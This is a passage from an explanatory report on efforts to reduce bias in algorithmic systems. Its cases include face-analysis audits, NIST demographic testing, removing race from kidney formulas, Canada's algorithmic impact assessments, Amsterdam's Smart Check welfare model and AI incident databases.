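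A smaller change would keep Meta's system but forbid it from reducing the total number of impressions. Alternatively, Meta could bear part of the cost by adjusting how it sets auction prices. Either would address the levelling down, but extra impressions cost money, and only the second change clearly spares the advertiser some of that cost.

### When court oversight was due to end

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives 27 June 2026 as the end of court oversight. Neither side seems to have announced what happened on that date. Unless the court approved an extension, Meta's obligation to meet the targets ended that day. The department was unlikely to want an extension, since President Trump's 2025 order made disparate-impact cases a low priority.

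The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, has no results for the last 22 months of the term. It lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering the period to August 2024. Meta did not update its own post about the system after December 2023.

Meta could have kept the system running voluntarily, as it did for job and credit ads, but loosened its settings without advertisers noticing. Researchers could check this by repeating the paired test, at a cost of $120 for three pairs of the hair ad.

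## Published error rates and prescribed changes in face recognition and medicine

Meta's housing ads became more balanced while a court could enforce numerical targets. Disparities have also shrunk without such targets. Companies improved their face-analysis software after researchers published its error rates, and Black patients received more kidney transplants after a national body changed how a medical formula was used and ordered hospitals to correct its past effects.

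### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru audited commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that labels a face as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. Of these people, 46% were darker-skinned, compared with as few as 5% in earlier test sets. The products made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, gives the error rates of Megvii's Face++ as 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women.

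The researchers sent the companies their paper in December 2017, about two months before The New York Times reported the results and named the companies. All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the gap in error rates between the groups with the most and fewest errors.

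| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies narrowed their gaps without making the software worse for any other group. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, hardly changed. Microsoft's errors on the about 270 darker-skinned women in the test fell from roughly 56 to four, a much larger drop than chance would produce.

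The audit probably caused much of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they released their new versions. The results for Amazon and Kairos also suggest that the whole industry had not improved by itself, since their gaps in 2018 resembled those of the named companies 15 months earlier. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Buolamwini and Raji also chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had publicly supported the first audit's concerns. For a stronger test, researchers could measure a dozen companies, publish the names of a random half, and measure them all again a year later.

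The size of the remaining gap depends on how one counts errors. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Buolamwini and Raji found. IBM counted only cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Buolamwini and Raji's method leaves out photographs in which the software found no face, so a product that often fails to detect darker-skinned people could still score well.

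### Whether the gains went beyond the test

A company that knows how outsiders will test its product can improve its results on that test without improving elsewhere. The researchers had not released their photographs by August 2018, but their paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the set. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) later tested Amazon's and Microsoft's products on the set and found far higher accuracy for darker-skinned women than the first audit had. The study warns that the companies may have trained their software on these photographs by then. An open-source classifier trained for the study still had a disparity similar to the one in the first audit.

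Disparities persisted on other tasks. *Saving Face* (2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on tasks that included labelling men and women, estimating age and detecting smiles. With few exceptions, all three did worst on darker-skinned people and on women. Clarifai, the only one that had not been publicly audited for labelling men and women, had notably larger disparities on that task than the other two.

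*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested whether software can find a face in a degraded image, a more basic step. Its error measure was 8.5% for lighter-skinned people and 9.7% for darker-skinned people. Among younger masculine-presenting adults, the software made 27 errors on darker-skinned people for every 20 on lighter-skinned people. These gaps are much smaller than those in the first audit, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

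Correcting the original defect also raised a consent problem. To diversify its training data, IBM collected photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. IBM left the face-recognition market in June 2020, during protests over racism and policing, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling their products to police, at least for a time. Tables of error rates do not capture these decisions to withdraw products.

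### NIST's tests of face recognition

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. Recognition software can make two kinds of error, which NIST calls false negatives and false positives. In a false negative, the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, who might then be unable to unlock their phone. In a false positive, it matches photographs of two different people, and police might question the wrong person.

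NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. In one-to-one matching, which compares one photograph with another, false-positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. However, according to a summary of the report reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019), NIST could not detect a difference in false positives between groups for some very accurate algorithms that search a database.

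NIST now publishes demographic results for each algorithm by name, and *FRTE Demographics* explains the method. NIST sets each threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches three in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. It then calculates this rate separately for 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and divides the highest rate by the lowest. The test uses high-quality portraits, so bad lighting cannot explain the differences. One possible cause is that developers trained the algorithm on too few people from a group.

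Even a tiny false-positive rate matters when police search a large database. If the software compares a photograph separately with N other people, and each comparison has a chance p of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the database contains 10,000 people from the same group as the person in the photograph. If each comparison has a one in 100,000 chance of a false match, the search has about a 10% chance of wrongly matching someone. If a false match is ten times more likely in each comparison, the search's chance of wrongly matching someone is 63%. Some search algorithms work differently, so NIST recommends testing them separately.

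Publishing the results gives developers a reason to compete. In 2022 the French company Idemia advertised that its algorithm had nearly identical false-match rates across groups and was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competing algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. A company will pick a flattering measure to advertise from the many NIST publishes, but rivals and customers can look up the others.

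NIST's demographic table, last updated in March 2025, dates every submission, so researchers could use it to check whether newer algorithms have smaller gaps. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that disparities were falling among the newest algorithms for age estimation, which shops and websites use to check whether customers are old enough. The tests that followed Gender Shades suggest that progress on one task may not carry over to another.

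Better algorithms help only if organisations install them. In a recent talk, Grother, who works on NIST's tests, presented large accuracy gains by one American developer between 2017 and 2026, and warned that customers may keep using old versions. Organisations may also misuse good software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted innocent shoppers, and false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Results from NIST's portraits are a poor guide to how a shop camera will perform, so the gap in error rates between demographic groups can be much larger in a shop than in the laboratory.

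### A kidney formula that adjusted for race

The second kind of correction changed a calculation directly. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means worse kidney function. The eGFR is calculated with a published clinical formula that has a few fixed terms, whereas most of the systems in earlier sections are machine-learning models.

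For decades, the common formulas also multiplied the result for Black patients by a fixed number. Studies in the 1990s had found higher creatinine in Black participants, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. One widely used formula multiplied the result by 1.159, so a Black patient's estimated kidney function was about 16% higher than that of a non-Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test result.

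This affected transplants because a patient who is not yet on dialysis builds up waiting time only once their eGFR is 20 or lower, and waiting time largely determines who gets a kidney from a deceased donor. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient both have an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment for race. The White patient qualifies, but the Black patient's adjusted result is 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is too high. The Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to 17.3. If it falls by two points a year, the Black patient qualifies about 1.4 years later than a White patient with the same results.

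Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that these patients would have reached the threshold sooner without the race adjustment. The usual estimates also did not match directly measured kidney function well, so removing race corrected one defect in an imprecise tool.

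The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national rules for transplants in the United States, prohibited formulas with a race adjustment from 27 July 2022. That rule did not restore the waiting time that people already on the list had lost. A second rule, which took effect on 5 January 2023, gave every kidney transplant programme a year to search its waiting list for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula. Programmes had to send OPTN the evidence, and OPTN then backdated those candidates' waiting time. OPTN had originally proposed only to encourage hospitals to take part, but the final rule required all of them to do so.

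### The effect on transplants

The first rule changed how people joined the list. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before July 2022 with the two years after. The share of Black candidates whose waiting time began with a blood test or similar result at registration, usually before they needed dialysis, rose from 34.8% to 46.1%. Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%.

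Other improvements are harder to attribute to the rule. A Black candidate's chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But the chance rose about as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, for Asian candidates, whose results the old formulas had never adjusted. Deaths on the waiting list fell for every group. The second rule began in the same period, so Li's figures combine the effects of both.

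Studies of the second rule have better comparisons. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, followed about 166,000 candidates from 14 months before the rule began to 14 months after. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. After the change, there was no apparent difference between the groups' death rates on the waiting list.

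A larger study by Khazanchi and colleagues covered January 2022 to June 2025. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that 21,119 candidates received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The researchers estimated the trend in transplants before the rule and looked for a jump when it began. Transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, with a margin of error from 3.5 to 7.0, and did not change significantly among other candidates.

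Growth in the supply of kidneys probably kept the extra transplants for Black candidates from reducing transplants for others. Total kidney transplants rose by 11% between Li's two periods. The study had 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate, so with a fixed supply the others would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings, which is outside the study's margin of error.

After the jump, the transplant rate for Black candidates declined slowly, but the rate for other candidates declined at the same pace, so this trend alone does not show that Black candidates lost their gains relative to other candidates. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* quotes a kidney specialist who says the policy repaid a historical debt and that getting onto the list is still the main obstacle.

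### Who did not get time back

Hospitals could restore a patient's waiting time only if they found an old blood test. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Extra time went to 109 of them, but 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Most of the others had left the list, died or already received a transplant.

The share of candidates who got waiting time back also varied between hospitals. The transplant researcher Jesse Schold suggests in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) that some hospitals may have searched better for old tests, and that patients with better access to care probably had more of them to find. If so, the remedy helped patients who had rarely seen doctors the least.

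*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes how OPTN tightened the rule in September 2025. Programmes must have written procedures for confirming each candidate's race and searching for old records, and must tell candidates whether they found any. Hospitals therefore still need to record race, even though the formula no longer uses it. Lapid, a Reuters reporter, writes that the researchers behind the 2026 study warned that efforts to stop collecting race data in a national kidney database could make such inequities harder to monitor.

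KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) described a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that had moved away from race-based tools. Each tool needs its own evidence, because removing race could make some predictions less accurate for the patients the change is meant to help.

### A biased model that did not use race

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The model was biased because, like the one in the earlier hospital example, it predicted medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The model did not use race, so removing race would not have fixed the bias.

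At the same risk score, Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. They contacted the developer, which found the same problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted health as well as cost. It reduced the excess chronic illnesses among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

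That figure comes from a test on existing records. There seems to be no published study of how many hospitals adopted a corrected version, or whether more Black patients then received extra care. Transplant researchers could answer similar questions about transplants because OPTN collects data on every candidate in the country, but nobody keeps a comparable national record of who gets extra care because of a commercial risk score.

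### What a general checklist leaves to the team

Obermeyer and colleagues had a precise defect and a way to measure it, but no authority over the hospitals that used the model. OPTN could identify one multiplier as the defect, recalculate each patient's result without it, and order every transplant programme to act. A team with a fairness checklist usually starts without a precise defect, a way to measure it, or the authority to order a change.

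Publicity can partly replace the authority to require changes when customers can compare rival products. A business unhappy with IBM's error rates could buy from Microsoft, but a patient cannot choose a hospital by its risk-scoring software. New York's hiring audits also rely on publicity, and job applicants have little more choice than patients.

Ordering a specific change works best when many organisations share the same defect. American hospitals used a handful of kidney formulas, so one rule could cover them all. Lenders' models differ much more. A regulator could order every bank to count rent payments, which helped recent immigrants in the earlier loan example, but this would not help applicants who gave up because the online form rejected their foreign payslips. The bank's own team would still have to find that problem, and a checklist that included user testing might help.

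## Impact assessments and fairness rules in public agencies

People who claim welfare or apply for a visa have even less choice than patients or job applicants. Many governments have written rules for their own use of AI. A common rule requires officials to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using a system.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government introduced impact assessments in April 2019. They cover systems that make or support decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a permit or admit a traveller. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a study of Canadian AI rules.

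The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the agency is doing to reduce it. Officials answer them when design begins and again before launch, then publish the second set of answers. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, nearly two-thirds of them for the system's effects on people and its data. The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, for steps such as consulting the people affected and checking that data is representative.

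An agency's share of the 169 risk points determines the system's impact level, which determines the agency's duties. The table lists some of these duties from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Risk score | Outside experts consulted | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
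|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The agency's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At every level, the directive requires an agency to set up procedures to test its data and model for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. From Level II upwards, the agency must also analyse the system's effects by gender and other characteristics, and tell the public that it uses automation. These are requirements about process, and the directive sets no limit on disparities.

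Mitigation can lower a system's impact level. An agency that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 62 points, may deduct 15% from its risk points. For example, a system with 95 risk points, 56% of the maximum, is in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its risk points fall to about 81, or 48%, and it drops to Level II, where the system may make the final decision by itself. With 61, it stays in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction rewards useful work, but it also means that one answer on the form can determine whether that requirement applies.

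The secretariat tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an agency gets no credit for steps it is unsure about. But on risk questions, a team that never looked into a risk can get a lower risk score than one that investigated and found a problem.

### Who checks the answers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks outside experts to confirm the system's impact level first. If they find wrong answers in the impact assessment, they should pause the review until the agency has dealt with the errors. They also examine evidence of bias testing but do not have to rerun the tests. The agency picks the reviewers, may pay them, and can publish a summary instead of the full review. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and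 tells agencies to manage it.

A larger gap is that Level I is the only level that requires no outside review. If an agency underestimates a system's risks and places it there, no outsider has to check the agency's answers.

One Level I system helps officers who recalculate employment insurance claims. It picks out cases in which a recalculation would probably change nothing, so that officers can deal with the others first. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the system a raw risk score of 30. That score may be fair, but if the model wrongly set aside cases more often for one group, its members could wait longer for money they were owed. The directive did not require an outside expert to check for this.

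The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed strengthening these checks. A senior official would approve a compliance summary for each system and send it to the secretariat before launch. Agencies would also record complaints and the cases in which staff overruled the system. The review proposed adding a question about whether officials had checked for variables that could stand in for protected characteristics. It also proposed dropping the duty to release source code, which would make it harder for outsiders to check a system.

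### How many assessments agencies publish

Agencies were slow to comply at first. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early Research Money article, cited a newspaper report that agencies had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. Western News (2024) reported 18 published assessments in April 2024. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reported 22 by that August, nearly half of them about immigration.

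These counts do not show how many agencies broke the rule. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in the government's first register of federal AI systems, published in November 2025. The register covers 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. Agencies use 86% of the systems internally, and only 39% were in production. Many search documents or write summaries and would not normally require an assessment, but others help officers process individual cases and might require one. As with New York's hiring audits, outsiders cannot tell how many required documents are missing.

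The register is also a poor guide to fairness. Das and colleagues found that entries focus on technical abilities and expected efficiency, and rarely cover how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. About a quarter omit what data the system uses. The researchers studied only the entries, so an agency with a vague entry may still test its model carefully.

### What the assessments changed

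Benoit Deshaies, an official who helped oversee the assessments, told Kaye that their quality had improved over five years but still varied. IT departments had completed many of the early ones alone, and Deshaies thought that technical staff might lack the background to judge effects on people's rights. Assessments improved when lawyers and subject specialists took part. This is the opinion of someone who helped run the programme, but the explanation is plausible.

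Published analyses have helped some people outside government. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, found that the immigration department had released its gender-based analysis of a tool for sorting applications to a youth work programme. Lawyers had previously requested such analyses with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants, which can help them ask better questions when a client is refused.

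None of this shows that an assessment made a system fairer. Officials may have changed designs while answering the questions, but the published forms do not record disparities before and after the assessment. Amsterdam kept much better records when it built a model to detect welfare fraud.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In the Netherlands, an algorithm played a major role in a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The government resigned over it. Another algorithm, in Rotterdam, targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The Dutch newspaper Trouw describes how Amsterdam set out to avoid similar failures.

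The city's model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers.

The safeguards went well beyond those in most fairness checklists. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register, officials assessed its effects on privacy and human rights and used a framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 pieces of information, such as income, assets and housing, and none on sex or nationality. One employee had to check each flagged application before a second investigated it and a third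 made the decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to keep staff from trusting the model too much.

Lighthouse Reports investigated the project with Trouw and MIT Technology Review and published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists its code and documentation but ran their tests on confidential data itself, so the journalists had to trust the totals they received. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation.

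### The fairness measure the city chose

Amsterdam had to decide which errors to equalise. The table gives four measures for the original model. A wrong flag is one placed on an application that did not need an investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
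| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with no problem who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the four measures and against Dutch applicants on the other. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice is defensible, but it allows more inequality than it seems to. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in this data did need an investigation. If the city had made the second measure exactly equal and those proportions had stayed the same, then among applicants with no problem, non-Dutch ones would still have been about 31% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. This is because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had no problem, so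 the same proportion of wrong flags would have fallen on fewer people.

Those proportions may themselves reflect bias, because the model learned from past investigations, in which caseworkers judged what was suspicious. If they were quicker to see problems in applications from foreigners, the data would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

Even when the groups differ in this way, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants could narrow both the gap in flags and the gap in wrong flags. Lighthouse therefore overstates the conflict when it argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. As in the earlier loan example, though, the city could not equalise every measure at once.

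### Testing and reweighting before the pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality.

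The caseworkers were also biased, but in different ways from the model. They were more likely to send women than men for an unnecessary investigation, and seemed to slightly favour non-Dutch applicants. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it was meant to replace.

The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had needed an investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the other two combinations.

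In a hypothetical dataset, 45 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants needed an investigation. The city could treat each group as if 52.5 of its applicants had needed one.

| Past cases (invented) | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigation | 45 | 1.17 | 52.5 |
| Western, did not | 55 | 0.86 | 47.5 |
| Non-Western, needed investigation | 60 | 0.88 | 52.5 |
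| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.19 | 47.5 |

A model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to treat a detail common among non-Western applicants, such as a certain housing situation, as a sign of a problem.

Reweighting nearly removed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Still, the new model looked considerably fairer than the caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on live applications.

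### What happened in the pilot

Smart Check screened every new welfare application from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse's dates. A flag could now lead to a real investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

The model also missed its other targets. Investigations mostly increased, and flagged applications were barely more likely to have a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

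The model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold suited the training data but was too low for the real population. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. The city could have raised the threshold.

The reversed bias is less well explained. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones. Chance may also have contributed, since Lighthouse gives no margin of error for the 22%. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and 15% of the men were wrongly flagged, chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in 13. The city had no caseworkers screening applications alongside the model, so it could not tell whether caseworkers would have done better in the same months.

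### Whether the safeguards failed or worked

Amsterdam's experience shows that good procedure does not guarantee a fair model. The city had money, time, expert staff and data on its applicants' nationality and sex, which many companies lack. It followed emerging best practices, according to MIT Technology Review's story on the Pulitzer Center site, but the model was still neither fair nor effective. None of the impact assessments prevented this. The bias correction passed its test but failed on new applicants, some of whom may have faced a stressful investigation for no reason.

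There is also a good case that the safeguards worked. Amsterdam measured how often Smart Check wrongly flagged people in different groups, found a disparity, tried to correct it, measured again in real use and stopped the pilot within months. If the city had relied on its pre-pilot results, it might have used Smart Check for years believing it was fair. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

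The second reading is more convincing about testing, and the first about paperwork and technical fixes. Repeated measurement by group exposed the problem, and the city could stop easily because the pilot was limited. However, the model also failed to save work, so the case does not show that the city would have given it up because of bias alone. The city would have made a stronger commitment by publishing, before the pilot, how large a disparity would make it stop.

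Dropping the model did not make welfare checks fair, because the city returned to caseworkers, who had shown biases of their own. The city can claim to have avoided a new source of unfairness, but reducing the caseworkers' biases would take separate work.

In September 2025, the city's public register listed the safeguards applied to Smart Check but did not mention that the model had failed. The entry correctly said the model was out of use, but still described it as fairer and more accurate than staff. Officials had evidently written that description before the pilot.

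### Whether governments follow their own rules

Amsterdam seems to have been unusually thorough. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies, and only three met all of its basic requirements. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems across 70 central government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and had entered only about 5% in the public register. Some of these systems were experiments or harmless office tools, so not every missing assessment is a serious risk, but an organisation cannot be sure a system is harmless without assessing it.

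In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system.

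The memorandum replaced a 2024 policy that explicitly required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Agencies must still consider civil rights in the newer assessments, but they have more freedom to decide what that involves. They also decide which of their systems count as high-impact, and their chief AI officers can waive individual practices. An agency can therefore improve its compliance record by reclassifying a system, without changing how the system treats people.

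New York City has stricter rules for private employers' hiring tools than for its own AI. In an audit published in 2023, separate from the one on hiring tools, the State Comptroller found that city agencies had "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. The auditors looked at four agencies, and City & State's *State comptroller* reports several of their findings:

- The police said that NIST had evaluated their face-recognition tool, but there was no evidence that they had reviewed the results or decided what accuracy they would accept.
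- The buildings department let façade inspectors use AI tools but did not know which ones they used, and did not consider itself responsible for overseeing them.
- Agencies reported 23 algorithmic tools to the city in 2020, but its public list included only 16.

The children's services agency did better. It kept detailed records and could show that it had taken steps against possible bias in its tools, including a model that selects child-protection investigations for extra review. Practice within the city therefore ranged from careless to careful, as one would expect when each agency makes its own rules.

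By April 2026 New York City had only partly carried out the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks. But some risk assessments were still voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. It had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. People whom a city system treats unfairly may therefore not know that it exists or where to complain.

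State agencies had similar problems. The Comptroller's office examined four of them in 2025 and found that none regularly audited its AI for accuracy or bias (Werner, 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*). Only the motor vehicles department had its own AI policy, and it had exempted its face-recognition system from it. Some employees had learned to use AI tools, but none had received training on risks such as bias.

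The city has since passed laws that could close some of these gaps. They create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools and their risks and to set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By late summer, City Hall had set aside money for six positions but had announced nothing more about the office's work.

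## What records of bias incidents can and cannot show

Several public databases record incidents in which AI systems cause harm. If fairness rules work, recorded bias incidents should become rarer where the rules apply, but nobody seems to have shown such a decline. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that discrimination reports fell in 2025 while the total number of AI incidents kept rising. These counts do not separate places with rules from places without them, and some of the strictest rules could not have caused the fall because the EU's duties for high-risk systems had not begun and Colorado's 2024 law never took effect.

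### How three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles about events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Human editors group reports of the same event into one entry. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so what a small group of people reads affects which incidents are recorded.

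The editors' own research also affects which incidents are recorded. AIID added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that the editors found this group by deliberately searching local news in Kosovo, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Another new entry concerns a woman whom Maryland police wrongly arrested in June 2021, allegedly because of a face-recognition lead, so the count for 2021 was still growing five years later.

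The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software to identify incidents instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Harm includes violations of human rights and labour rights, so discrimination can qualify. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. One bias case could therefore appear several times, for example when someone sues and again when a court rules.

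The third database, AIAAIC, is a hand-curated collection of "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation.

### The newest counts

AIID's entry numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. In November, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. It uses broad categories, classifying the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident and a forecast of job losses in Germany as a hazard. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined records from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD up to September 2026 and removed duplicates and reports without actual harm. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 only from the OECD.

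Most recorded incidents do not concern bias. In the AI Incident Database's breakdown of 988 incidents by type, 219 fall under "Discrimination and Toxicity", which also covers exposing users to hate speech and other toxic content. Of these, 115 are cases of unfair discrimination or misrepresentation, and some of the rest may involve systems that work less well for one group. Bias cases therefore make up between 12% and 22% of the 988.

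The mix of reported incidents has since shifted towards scams and deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify AIID's entries, attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those in 2025. If journalists and volunteers spent more time on deepfakes that year, they may have had less time for cases of discrimination, which could explain some of the fall in reports of it.

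Classification is also uncertain. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents, a very small sample. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on its risk level under the EU AI Act, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The initiative plans to reclassify the whole database with a different model and new instructions, which could change the number of discrimination cases even if nobody adds an entry.

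### How records can double while incidents fall

The number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = decisions made × incidents per decision × share of incidents recorded.

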